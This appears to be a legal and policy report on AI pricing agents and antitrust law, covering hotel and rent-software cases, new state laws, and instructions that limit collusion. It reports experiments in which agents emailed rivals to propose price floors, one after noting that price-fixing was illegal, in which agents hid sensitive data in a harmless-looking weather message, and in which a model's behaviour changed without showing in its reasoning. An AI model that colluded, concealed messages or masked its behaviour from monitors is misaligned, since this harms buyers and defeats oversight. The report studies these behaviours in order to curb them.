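The guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its recommendations. They dropped that claim on appeal and argued only that the separate licences, taken together, had raised prices. The Ninth Circuit therefore assumed that the hotels had no agreement with each other, and upheld the dismissal. Each licence required the hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply the software, but it didn't limit the hotel's prices or stop it from using other tools. The judges compared Cendyn to a market research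 firm that advises several hotels. The firm's clients may all learn that guests will pay for a late check-out, but they have as much reason to compete as before.

The guests also objected that the software had moved the hotels from filling rooms to maximising profitability, even when that left more rooms empty. The court answered that, if this had happened, "it would not be anticompetitive for a firm to maximize profitability". This gives some reassurance to a seller who sets a pricing agent the same goal without any understanding with competitors, because the instruction is not itself an unlawful agreement.

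The Ninth Circuit said its analysis might change if a vendor shared competitors' confidential information. It also warned that being free to reject a recommendation doesn't protect sellers who have agreed to follow it, citing a 1960 case in which car dealers broke the law by agreeing to use a non-binding price list as a starting point. The court did not decide whether a seller restrains trade by independently handing binding pricing decisions to a third party. Using a pricing agent is often much like this, since nobody approves each price.

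The American Antitrust Institute (2025) urged a larger panel of the court to rehear the case, saying the software used the hotels' non-public information to make recommendations. But the guests had alleged only that each hotel supplied such data, not that Cendyn used one hotel's data in its recommendations to another. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 20 April 2026.

### The same vendor in Atlantic City

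On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a lawsuit against Cendyn and several casino-hotels in Atlantic City. The trial court had dismissed it because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged a "rim", meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. When deciding whether to dismiss a case like this, judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and ask whether they make an unlawful agreement plausible.

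The guests alleged that Cendyn's software processed current, non-public prices and occupancy data from each hotel and its competitors. They claimed each hotel knew that the others supplied data too, and that the software used all of this data to make its recommendations. They also alleged that the hotels accepted the recommendations 90 percent of the time. Hotels kept the final say over prices, but according to the complaint they were supposed to override the software only in "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored them on how often they did so.

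Similar behaviour alone isn't enough to show an agreement, so US courts look for additional evidence, called "plus factors". The Third Circuit accepted three kinds. The hotels had a motive, because they had struggled financially for years. They also kept rates high when each could have gained guests by charging less. And there were signs of a common plan, including the data exchange and a former Cendyn executive's advice to avoid a "race to the bottom". The hotels had adopted the software at different times between 2004 and 2018, but that didn't matter because the guests' case rested on how the hotels all used it afterwards.

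The argument about the hotels' self-interest is weaker than the court suggests. Casino-hotels want full rooms because guests gamble, so the judges expected a hotel with falling occupancy to lower its rates. They wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion. According to the complaint, the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 but charged 25 percent more, which implies about 19 percent more room revenue. Rooms brought in about 19 percent of the industry's revenue and casinos about 55 percent. Even if gambling revenue also fell by 5 percent, the hotels would lose about 2.8 percent of total revenue, less than the 3.6 percent they gained from rooms.

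Higher prices could therefore leave the hotels better off as a group. A single hotel might still gain by undercutting the others, but not if they cut their prices too, and a hotel can expect that response without any agreement. Elsewhere in the opinion, the judges acknowledge that sellers in concentrated markets may avoid cutting prices for this reason. General inflation, about 14 percent over the same three years, also explains part of the increase.

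The alleged data exchange is stronger evidence. A hotel acting alone has little reason to let competitors benefit from its confidential occupancy figures unless it expects something in return. The court saw few legitimate business reasons for doing so in these circumstances.

The Third Circuit did not decide whether the hotels had agreed to anything, how the software works or whether one hotel's data affected another's recommendations. The guests now have to support their allegations with evidence. The trial court had found no allegation in the same complaint that Cendyn pooled the data. The appeals judges replied that plaintiffs can't be expected to explain proprietary software before they have had a chance to obtain information about it.

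### How far the two rulings differ

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) considers the rulings largely compatible, because the plaintiffs alleged different facts. The Atlantic City plaintiffs kept their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other, and they alleged that the software used competitors' non-public data. The firm also points to how closely the hotels followed the software's recommendations.

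That last difference is smaller than it looks, because the Las Vegas guests cited the same 90 percent figure, from Cendyn's marketing, and also said that staff needed special permission to override the software. The Ninth Circuit thought hotels might follow the recommendations out of trust or convenience. Good independent advice could also have a 90 percent acceptance rate, and a vendor's claim about its customers in general doesn't show what any particular hotel did. The alleged scoring of overrides is more useful evidence, because it suggests that the vendor discouraged independent pricing.

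Lower courts have also tended to allow or dismiss cases depending on whether the software pooled competitors' data. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* describes a 2023 ruling that let tenants' claims against RealPage and its customers go ahead. The evidence of an agreement that most persuaded the judge was that each landlord gave RealPage confidential data knowing that competitors had to do the same. The article also warns that the Third Circuit's general scepticism about pricing algorithms could make such lawsuits easier to bring. A seller may therefore have to defend itself in court even if its vendor keeps customers' data separate, because plaintiffs don't have to know whether the vendor pools data when they sue.

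### A notice from the platform

The EU's Court of Justice considered a shared online booking system in its *Eturas* ruling of January 2016. Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through the system, called E-TURAS. In August 2009, its administrator sent them a message through the system saying it would cap online discounts at 3 percent. The software then enforced the cap, although an agency could still offer a larger discount by taking extra steps.

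The court held that sending the message did not, on its own, prove that an agency had read it. But if an agency knew the message's content, a court could presume that it had joined a concerted practice, unless it had distanced itself by clearly objecting to the administrator or reporting the matter to the authorities. Evidence that the agency had regularly given discounts above 3 percent could also rebut the presumption.

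A seller can therefore break EU competition law without contacting a rival. Suppose a vendor tells all its customers that its repricer will stop undercutting other customers. A grinder seller who reads the notice and carries on as before is in much the same position as the travel agencies. The seller would not learn this from a notice that promised "better profit optimisation".

### The RealPage settlements

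The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that landlords shared confidential lease data through its software and used it to align rents. The department later added several large landlords to the case. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' non-public data when its software calculates a rent. It can still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old, but the models can't estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.

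RealPage also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited rent reductions or aligned prices among competing customers, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. The department reached separate settlements with landlords, including Greystar, the country's largest landlord.

RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, and a settlement doesn't establish what the law requires of other companies. But vendors can learn from the terms which software designs US enforcers object to. The terms cover shared information and features that align prices, so they would not prevent separate pricing agents from reaching high prices using only public data.

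### New state laws

Some US states have passed laws specifically about shared pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers products and services of every kind. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method used by two or more people that relies on competitor data to influence prices. The definition doesn't exclude public data, so it could cover an ordinary repricer that tracks rivals' offers.

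Using such a tool remains lawful by itself. AB 325 prohibits using or distributing the tool as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. AB 325 also makes cases under California's competition law easier to bring. Plaintiffs must still allege facts that make an agreement plausible, but they no longer need to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

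New York and New Jersey have passed laws on rents. They differ mainly in how they treat public data.

| | California, AB 325 | New York, rent-software law | New Jersey, FAIR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | All | Residential rents | Residential rents |
| In force | January 2026 | December 2025, partly blocked since September 2026 | July 2027 |
| Main rule for users | No use as part of an unlawful agreement, and no coercion | No knowing or reckless use of recommendations from coordinating software | No paying for a covered coordinator's services |
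| Can public data alone trigger the rule? | Yes, if there is also an agreement or coercion | Yes, as the court read the blocked provision | Generally no |

New York's law was the first statewide ban of its kind, according to Multifamily Dive. RealPage challenged it as a restriction on free speech. On 29 September 2026, the federal judge in *RealPage v. James* temporarily blocked the state's attorney general from enforcing the provision aimed at landlords. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) explains that the judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which a state can restrict only in a way that reasonably fits the state's purpose.

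The judge found that the provision probably failed this test because it covered public as well as non-public data. As written, it would stop a landlord from following the advice of a consultant who collected public rents and analysed them with software. She called the decision a "close call". MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026) reports that New York had argued that the law regulates conduct, not speech, and that landlords who use the recommendations form a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

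Landlords can still face legal action over the software. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) reports that the order doesn't stop private lawsuits or affect general competition law. The order also leaves in place a separate ban on facilitating agreements among landlords not to compete, including by operating or licensing such software. Monterose's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* (2026) reports that the attorney general asked the judge on 14 October to reconsider, and that by 28 October RealPage had urged the judge to keep the order in place.

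New Jersey's governor signed the FAIR Act on 20 July 2026. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks it may be harder to challenge than New York's provision because it focuses on competitors' non-public information and parallel pricing. But the act's definition of "nonpublic" includes any information that isn't available free of charge, so a landlord whose software uses a paid market database could fall under the law even if anyone can buy access. The act exempts spreadsheets that require human analysis and don't use AI.

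The New York ruling could also affect other laws that restrict pricing recommendations. California's law may be less vulnerable because it targets agreements and coercion rather than the recommendations themselves.

### What raises or lowers a seller's exposure

A promise between competitors about prices is enough to break the law in the US and the EU. The other facts in this checklist matter mostly in combination, as evidence that the firms agreed on prices or set them independently.

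| Fact to check | Raises exposure | Lowers exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with competitors | Any understanding about prices, which software to use or whether to follow it | The seller chose the software alone and recorded its reasons |
| Data behind the prices | Competitors' current non-public prices, sales or occupancy | The seller's own data and freely available public prices |
| What the seller knows | It knows that rivals have accepted the same restriction or share data for a common purpose | It has no such knowledge, or it objected and priced differently |
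| Control over prices | The vendor restricts, scores or discourages overrides | Staff can change any price without a penalty, and do |
| Recommendations followed | Nearly all, combined with shared confidential data | Regular departures for the seller's own reasons |
| Product features | Limits on price cuts, or alignment with the vendor's other customers | Separate calculations for each customer |
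| Vendor's advice | Promises that customers will avoid price wars with each other | Better forecasts or less manual work |
| Goal given to the software | Profit for a group of competitors, or an agreed exception for a rival | The seller's own profit or revenue |
| Full automation | Automatic acceptance of a shared vendor's prices, which *Gibson* left undecided | Limits the seller sets itself and prices it reviews |
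| Place and product | Rental housing in New York or, from July 2027, New Jersey; any tool in California that uses competitor data, if there is also an agreement or coercion | A market without special rules, though general competition law still applies |

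## Liability when no person agreed to anything

Suppose the two grinder sellers use pricing agents from different vendors, share no data and never speak to each other, and that both agents still learn to charge 1.925 and punish price cuts. Buyers then pay as much as they would to a cartel, even though nobody has agreed to anything.

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, describes almost the same case, in which two managers adopt learning software that neither understands. Profits dip while the software experiments, then prices and profits rise, and each manager independently decides to keep it. Harrington concludes that neither firm has violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act. EU law has a similar gap. Brambilla (2026), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, points out that a cartel requires an agreement or concerted practice, while this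 kind of collusion happens without any human involvement.

### Why the law tolerates tacit collusion

Harrington explains that US cartel law prohibits the communication that leads to collusion, not the collusion itself, even though the collusion is what harms buyers.

One reason is that courts have no workable remedy. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, wrote in 1988 that such pricing is undesirable, but that a court can hardly order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". A judge could order a particular price instead, but would have to keep revising it as costs changed. In the grinder market, the competitive price rises from 1.473 to 1.563 when the cost of supplying a grinder rises from 1.00 to 1.10.

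Courts also struggle to recognise tacit collusion from prices. When crude oil becomes more expensive, petrol stations all raise their prices at about the same time. A station that raises its price to invite rivals to follow can produce the same pattern of prices. The two cases differ in what the managers expected, which nobody can observe, so courts look for evidence of communication instead.

### Does an agent's conduct count as its owner's?

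A US company can be criminally liable for an employee's price-fixing even if the employee disobeyed express instructions. Harrington doubts that courts would treat software the same way, because the software would have to take part in a "meeting of minds". He cites the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer can follow rules for handling symbols without understanding them. An agent that understood its own pricing would still have to understand why its rival's agent was keeping prices high.

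This argument is harder to make about language models. In Andon Labs' simulations, Claude Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was illegal and later considered proposing it. But the grinder case doesn't depend on whether the agents understand what they are doing, because two human managers who both charge 1.925, knowing that a cut would start a price war, also act lawfully if they haven't communicated. Even if the law treats an agent's conduct as its owner's, the owner can't be liable for something they could lawfully have done themselves.

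In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission compares an algorithm to an employee working under a firm's "direction or control", so a firm involved in illegal pricing can't escape liability on the grounds that an algorithm set its prices. This principle applies only if the pricing is illegal, and it is legal for a firm to adapt independently to its rivals' prices.

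*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), holds businesses responsible for the outcomes of pricing decisions shaped by AI and expects them to understand, test and govern their systems. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) warns businesses that they are responsible if an agent does something illegal, though this guidance concerns consumer law. Neither document makes tacit collusion a cartel. In its March 2026 blog post, the CMA says that the UK prohibition applies to algorithms that react predictably to rivals only if the conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. It warns that more advanced agents might learn to coordinate without human intent, but doesn't say whether that would be unlawful.

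The US Justice Department took a similar position in a 2017 note that Harrington quotes. It said competitors that independently adopt the same or similar pricing algorithms are "unlikely" to face antitrust liability, even if this makes interdependent pricing more likely. Other lawyers argued that year that a company can't blame its software, because programmers can build in compliance with the Sherman Act. Harrington replies that, under current law, compliance would only mean stopping agents from communicating in ways that are illegal for managers, so agents that coordinated through their prices alone would still comply.

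### When the agents send messages

In Andon Labs' vending-machine tests, agents emailed competitors to propose price floors without being told to. Real sellers whose agents did this would be in a weaker legal position. Under the European Commission's guidelines, even a one-way disclosure of future prices, such as an email or chat message, is enough for a concerted practice if a competitor accepts it and acts on it. As in *Eturas*, the Commission presumes that recipients use the information unless they object or report the contact.

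Suppose seller 1's agent offers seller 2's agent a truce at 1.925. If the law treats the agent like an employee, seller 1 has contacted a competitor, even though its owner never saw the message. Seller 2's position is less clear. According to the guidelines, an email to the personal addresses of a competitor's employees doesn't by itself show that they should have known what it said. Seller 2 could argue that no person opened the message, but a court could answer that the agent responsible for seller 2's prices did.

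In *AI and Consumer Markets*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig expects UK authorities to consider concerted-practice claims when agents exchange pricing signals without human instruction. In the US, Harrington's assumption that agents use only ordinary market data would not hold if the agents exchanged messages. A prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that an exchange between two programs was an agreement between their owners.

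A columnist in Mint expected in 2017 that the law would be unable to reach profit-maximising agents. In June 2026 the same columnist wrote that the doctrine that does reach them "may reach too far". Comparing agents with employees could extend liability too far if it made a shop owner liable for a message that nobody at the shop had asked for or read.

The seller has some control, because it or its vendor decides whether the agent can contact anyone. But reading the agent's messages may not reveal what it shares. The CMA cites an experiment in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather.

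Competitors also learn from posted prices, but the Commission regards advertised prices, such as those at petrol stations, as useful to buyers. It is more suspicious of announcements about future prices, which don't commit the seller to anything. A price that an agent posted for a few seconds at night, when hardly anyone could buy, would be harder to classify.

### Has any authority brought such a case?

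No authority appears to have brought a case based only on separate agents that learned to collude. Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025) reports "next to no precedent" on AI tools that lead to anticompetitive outcomes. A survey on Mondaq of enforcement up to March 2026 includes no such case. The CMA's investigation of hotel chains, opened in February 2026, concerns suspected sharing of sensitive information through a data provider. Polish investigations of banks and drug wholesalers also involve suspected data sharing. Italy's competition authority examined airlines' pricing algorithms on routes to Sicily and Sardinia, but closed its inquiry in July 2025 without starting enforcement proceedings.

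In the same month, Linsey McCallum, then a senior Commission official, said that several cartel investigations involving algorithmic pricing were under way. Those investigations could equally have involved shared software or people using algorithms to run an ordinary cartel.

EU authorities might also try Article 102, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. Business at OECD, a business group, accepted in a 2023 paper that tacit collusion may sometimes be an abuse by firms that are dominant together. Two small grinder sellers among many on a marketplace would probably not be dominant, even together.

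### Banning certain pricing algorithms

Harrington proposes prohibiting pricing algorithms that have certain properties, whether or not anyone agreed to use them. He argues that an agent's strategy, unlike a manager's thoughts, is in principle observable. An investigator can read the code or, if the code is too complex, feed the software different prices and costs and see how it responds. Harrington suggests basing the ban on Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and doesn't require an agreement.

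The difficulty is deciding which properties to ban. In a simplified market with two prices and constant costs, Harrington would ban any algorithm whose price depends on a rival's past prices. He stresses that this would be the wrong rule for a real market, where past prices also help a seller estimate demand. To find better rules, he proposes running many simulated markets and looking for properties that are common among agents that reach high prices and rare among agents that compete. Researchers would then repeat the simulations with those properties banned, to check that collusion becomes rarer and competitive prices don't change. A promising rule has a high likelihood ratio:

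$$LR=\frac{\Pr(\text{banned}\mid\text{collusive})}{\Pr(\text{banned}\mid\text{competitive})}$$

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pricing agents are collusive. The table compares two imaginary bans.

| | Broad ban | Narrow ban |
|---|---|---|
| Collusive agents caught, out of 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Competitive agents caught, out of 950 | 570 | 38 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 15 |

The narrow ban does ten times better by this measure, but it misses 20 collusive agents. It still catches more competitive agents than collusive ones because competitive agents are much more common.

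Harrington is hopeful because the useful features of pricing software, such as learning about demand and adjusting quickly to changes, don't depend on rewarding or punishing rivals. Tran and Yu's model gives reason for doubt. It learned to match price cuts as a defence, but the same behaviour enforced a high price when the model faced a copy of itself. Testing the model on its own couldn't have shown whether matching would act as a defence or keep the price high.

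A seller unaware that its pricing software had a banned property couldn't have discovered this from its accounts. If a test had been published, the seller could have asked its vendor for the result or chosen software that regularly tests itself, as Harrington suggests. It would be reasonable to expect this of a small shop if vendors ran the test and repeated it after updates.

### Widening the idea of agreement

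Fisher, writing for the American Antitrust Institute, wants courts to make tacit agreements easier to prove under the existing Sherman Act. He draws on an old argument by the judge and scholar Richard Posner that a seller in a concentrated market makes an implicit offer when it raises its price, and its rivals accept by raising theirs. Fisher adds that courts have relied on the belief that cartels are unstable, although newer evidence links concentrated markets to long-lasting cartels. If that evidence is right, the present standard of proof lets too many cartels escape liability.

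Even Posner did not fully apply this argument as a judge. In a 2010 opinion that Harrington quotes, he wrote that Section 1 forbids sellers from agreeing not to compete but doesn't require them to compete.

Fisher proposes to solve the remedy problem with an order that stops competitors from using a shared pricing algorithm when it raises prices. The grinder sellers don't share an algorithm, so a court could only order each of them to change how its own agent responds to the other, which raises Breyer's objection again.

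The theory also fits poorly when neither seller knew that its agent had made or accepted an offer. To avoid liability, a seller might have to refuse to follow any price increase by a rival, even when both sellers' costs had risen.

### Making the seller check

A seller could instead be liable for failing to prevent or correct collusive prices. *Algorithmic Collusion: Corporate Accountability and the Application of Art. 101 TFEU*, an article in *European Papers*, proposes requiring firms to design their algorithms to comply with competition law, and to correct anticompetitive outcomes even if they followed the design guidelines. These duties are meant to cover autonomous algorithms, whose conduct is harder to attribute to a firm than that of algorithms with predictable reactions.

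Under the European Commission's approach, a firm can be liable when a third party passes its sensitive information to competitors, if the firm could reasonably have foreseen this and accepted the risk. Applying this standard to pricing agents would be a further step, but the argument for it gets stronger as regulators publish warnings. It would also remove a seller's reason for deliberately not checking what its agent does.

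A shop owner still can't tell from a general warning what its own agent is doing. To correct a high price, the owner would need to know the competitive price, which depends on demand and on its rival. The correction would also be expensive, since a grinder seller that cut its price from 1.925 to 1.473 would lose about a third of its profit once its rival followed. It might be fair to expect a seller to ask the vendor why a rival keeps following its price increases, or to arrange a test after a specific warning, but it would be unfair to expect it to recognise collusion from a rise in profit.

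A duty to price competitively would be easier to enforce if vendors had to keep each seller's instructions and the data needed for Hartline and colleagues' regret test. The test looks for price cuts that would have raised a seller's profit. Because it ignores intent, an audit could catch missed cuts even if the seller was unaware of them. But current cartel law doesn't require sellers to pass such a test, so lawmakers would have to create the duty. Most small shops would also have too little data for the test.

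### Leaving the law as it is

*Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?* (Gardner and Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that no new rules are needed. Gardner and Londoño say that firms have to track their rivals to compete on price, and that software makes this cheaper and gives small sellers tools that only large companies could once afford. They argue that the experiments show collusion only under narrow conditions, especially in concentrated markets that no new seller can enter, so governments should lower barriers to entry instead.

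Entry weakened collusion in Calvano and colleagues' simulations but didn't eliminate it. The field studies of German petrol stations and Amazon sellers also found higher margins or prices in some markets, even though listing a product on Amazon is relatively easy. The evidence for harm therefore comes from real markets as well as artificial experiments, though neither field study shows independent agents learning to collude.

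This approach requires nothing of a seller who doesn't know that its pricing agent is colluding. Sellers can use repricing tools without fear of an investigation, which is useful because these tools often lower prices. But if a seller's agent learns to collude, the seller keeps the extra profit and has no reason to find out where it came from.

### Changing the outcome without finding fault

British law offers a way to deal with high prices without first deciding whether the sellers did anything wrong. The CMA says it may be able to use a market investigation to remedy coordination without proving that businesses reached a common understanding. The remedies include ordering a company to sell parts of its business, according to the Mondaq survey. A less drastic one could require changes to pricing software.

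An order would suit the unaware grinder seller better than a fine, because the seller couldn't have known that its agent was colluding and the order would tell it what to change. But a seller that had suspected collusion would also escape punishment, and the order alone wouldn't refund buyers. An investigation of a whole market would also be hard to justify for two sellers of coffee grinders, however much their customers were overpaying.

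## Setting limits when a pricing agent is given its goal

If two sellers of coffee grinders use pricing agents, limits on those agents will have to come mostly from the sellers or their vendors. Whoever sets up an agent decides what it maximises and over what period, what it sees about rivals, how often it changes prices and whom it can contact. They also decide what it may not do, when a person must approve a price and what to record. Each of these choices can block one route to high prices, though a few can also create a new one.

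### The goal and its horizon

An agent that counts only current profit won't keep its price high out of fear of retaliation. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two such short-sighted DeepSeek agents charged the competitive price. Two built on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini priced well below that level, averaging 1.046 for a grinder that costs 1.00 to supply. At that price, each seller would earn about a tenth of the competitive profit. Counting only current profit also makes an agent ignore repeat customers and next week's stock.

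The time over which the agent is told to maximise profit has to be short compared with the time rivals take to react. If a rival's software responds every five minutes, it has about 2,000 chances to react in a week, so "Maximise this week's profit" gives the agent a long time to plan over. It is safer to ask the agent for the price that would earn the most if competitors kept their current prices.

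Changing what the agent is told to maximise is less dependable. An agent told to sell as many units as possible should charge the lowest price allowed. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a conference position paper, tested this with a small DeepSeek model in the grinder market. The model charged 1.839 on average when told to maximise demand and 1.669 when told to maximise profit. The margins of error overlap, but the new goal didn't bring prices down.

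### Rival data and repricing speed

An agent that can't see a rival's prices can't punish a price cut. In the fragility study, when one of two DeepSeek agents couldn't see its rival's prices, the average price fell from 22 to 7 percent above the competitive level. With GPT-5-mini, the average price also fell, but only to 42 percent above that level, from 57. The agent that couldn't see prices also lost out, because in a typical run it stayed at 1.60 while its rival undercut it at 1.55.

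Hiding public prices can also backfire. Hansen and colleagues showed that sellers who ignore each other's prices can misjudge demand and drift towards the monopoly price. Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar result in simulated algorithms that buy and sell stored electricity. Given only a profit goal, past market prices and their own payoffs, the algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin suggest the cause could be imperfect exploration, meaning the algorithms had tried too few alternatives, rather than excessive sophistication.

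Their remedies are to require decentralised learning, where the algorithms learn separately, or to intervene while they learn. Both are meant for a regulator, but a vendor could avoid training its customers' agents together and keep some random price tests running. Tests that try a bad price lose a little profit. In the simulations of Hansen and colleagues, random prices in 1 percent of periods were enough to keep prices near the competitive level.

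A better limit on data is to let the agent use public prices but not competitors' private ones. This makes the seller's forecasts somewhat less accurate, but it blocks the route to collusion that the US rent studies examined and removes one of the facts that courts treat as evidence of an agreement.

Slower repricing obstructs trial-and-error learning in a live market, because learning takes tens of thousands of periods. But it hardly weakens retaliation once agents know how to retaliate. A one-period punishment deters any seller with a discount factor above 0.65, so if an owner values profit a year away 10 percent less than profit today, prices would have to stay fixed for about four years before the punishment stopped working. Slowing only one agent can even raise prices, because it creates the same difference in speed that kept prices high for the slow and fast grinder sellers. The slower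 seller also risks losing the Buy Box while its price is out of date.

### Contact with other sellers

Blocking messages to competitors prevents agents from explicitly agreeing on prices and has almost no downside for an ordinary shop. In Andon Labs' simulations, agents with email repeatedly proposed price floors. The block should be a technical setting, because Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could be illegal and proposed floors anyway. The block doesn't prevent tacit collusion, since Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices with no way to communicate.

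### Telling the agent not to collude

The effect of a one-sentence ban on collusion depends heavily on the model. In the experiments below, both sellers' agents received the added instruction. The competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925.

| Model | Added instruction | Average price without it | Average price with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Avoid collusion | 2.312 | 1.044 |
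| GPT-5.4 | Avoid intentional and tacit collusion | 1.554 | 1.474 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7-billion-parameter version | Avoid intentional and tacit collusion | 1.669 | 1.900 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | A regulator monitors this market and may impose penalties | 1.730 | 1.582 |

In five runs of GPT-5-mini in the fragility study, a ban pushed prices almost down to cost. The next two rows come from the certification paper, which ran the small DeepSeek model 20 times for 300 periods. With the ban, its price rose while its profit gain index fell from 0.44 to 0.19, so buyers and sellers both lost. When told to collude, the model charged less (1.782), although the margins of error overlap. Adding a definition of a cartel raised the price further, to 2.068. The paper's explanation is that the extra text made the model less rational.

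GPT-5.4 followed the same ban and charged the competitive price. However, the agents in the paper started with one round of prices close to the competitive level. The result therefore shows that a ban can keep agents at that level, but not that it would lower a price that is already high.

The last row is from *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, which used the two prompts of Fish and colleagues and ran each condition seven times. With the first prompt, the warning lowered the average price, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. The study reports no statistical test of the warning itself. Switching to the second prompt, which says that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, lowered the price more than the warning did, to 1.398. This change is easy for a seller to make, but it isn't dependable, because GPT-4 agents with the same prompt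 averaged 1.689.

Where a ban is placed may also matter. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, a ban worked best at the end of the user's request. Neither 2026 paper tested whether this holds for pricing.

### When a person has to approve

A person who can reject the agent's price can break a pattern of high prices that software would maintain. In Normann and colleagues' laboratory market, prices were lower when participants could override an agent's recommendations than when they had no agent.

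*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) shows mathematically how much one person can change a market run by pricing agents. In its model, $N$ sellers have no costs, and buyers choose the lowest price, up to a maximum of 1. The agents' strategies form an equilibrium, so no seller can gain by switching strategy alone. A person then replaces one agent and prices without regret, which means earning on average at least about as much as the best single price would have earned.

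Suppose this seller used to receive an equal share of the highest possible profit, $1/N$. Switching can't have increased its profit, so it still earns at most $1/N$. If it had charged some price $p$ throughout, it would have earned $p$ whenever all rivals charged more. Since that can't have beaten $1/N$ either, the rivals' lowest price was above $p$ in at most a share $1/(Np)$ of rounds. Adding this up over all values of $p$ gives

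$$\text{average market price}\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}+\int_{1/N}^{1}\frac{dp}{Np}=\frac{1+\ln N}{N}$$

With ten sellers, the average price can't exceed 0.33, even if it was 1 before the switch. Collina and colleagues prove that the same limit holds when the seller who switches is any seller who earned no more than the median profit. If any three sellers switch, the limit is 0.41 regardless of how many sellers there are, and if any five switch, it is 0.09.

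The result gives little assurance for two grinder sellers, because the limit for $N=2$ is 0.85. It also fails if the agents can adapt to whoever has switched, and prices can then stay high in a market of any size. It applies to a person who sets prices, not one who approves whatever the software proposes. An owner with thousands of products can't price them all by hand, so approval has to be reserved for exceptions, such as a large increase when costs haven't changed. Deciding what counts as an exception is a matter of judgement.

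### What to record

A seller should keep records of its costs, prices and sales, each version of the agent's instructions, the model used, the rival prices the agent saw, and the probabilities behind any random price tests. Without these records, nobody can run the regret test or reconstruct the market to test a forced price cut. Storing them is cheap, but they don't lower prices by themselves and could later be used against the seller.

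The agent's written reasoning is a poor substitute for checking its prices, because it may not show a change in behaviour. The certification paper altered the small DeepSeek model's internal activity, a technique called steering, using the difference between its activity at moments that had led to higher profits and at moments that had led to lower ones. The average price was 1.494 when the model was steered one way and 1.766 when it was steered the other way. A model that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion between 32 and 34 percent in every condition, and none of the seven models used as judges detected the change in behaviour.

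### A profit instruction, rewritten

Suppose seller 1's instruction is "Maximise profit on my coffee grinders." A more careful version could read as follows.

| Clause | What it is meant to prevent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "Set the price that would earn me the most if competitors kept their current prices." | Keeping prices high for fear of retaliation | Theory, and experiments with short-sighted agents that used different wording |
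| "Never charge less than 1.20." | Prices too close to cost | Judgement, prompted by the GPT-5-mini results |
| "Pricing below a competitor usually sells more." | Reluctance to cut prices | Evidence from two models, as part of a longer prompt |
| "Use my own records and public prices, and no other information about competitors." | Coordination through shared private data | Partly the rent studies, partly legal risk |
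| "Change the price at most once an hour." | Fast learning from trial and error | Judgement; may backfire if rivals are faster |
| "Do not contact other sellers or reply to them. Forward their messages to me." | Agreements between agents | Evidence that agents make them; also needs a technical block |
| "Ask me before charging more than 1.65, or raising the price by over 5 percent in a week if my costs are unchanged." | A steady climb that nobody notices | Judgement, with indirect support from experiments on overriding agents |
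| "Record every price, the sales and costs, and the competitors' prices you used." | Nothing directly; it makes later tests possible | The data requirements of those tests |
| "Avoid both intentional and tacit collusion." | Any remaining collusion | Conflicting evidence; keep it only if it works with the chosen model |

The seller should calculate the minimum price from its own costs and overheads, because a high floor would keep prices up. The new version also leaves out the advice not to undermine profitability. Fish and colleagues tested two prompts, and the one that included this advice led to higher prices.

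Nobody has tested these clauses together, and they may interact. GPT-5-mini agents with both a short horizon and a ban on collusion charged 1.033, so the first and last clauses together could push the price down to the minimum. The seller, or more realistically its vendor, should test the complete instruction in a simulated market before using it and after every change of model.

### What a seller gives up by acting alone

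The fragility study's prices allow an estimate of how much profit these limits cost. The profits below are calculated from the grinder market's demand formula, and the two middle rows use prices from single representative runs.

| Seller 1's agent | Seller 2's agent | Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Patient | 1.80 and 1.80 | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| Short-sighted | Patient | 1.60 and 1.65 | 0.298 | 0.264 |
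| Patient, can't see rival's prices | Patient | 1.60 and 1.55 | 0.248 | 0.277 |
| Short-sighted | Short-sighted | 1.47 and 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

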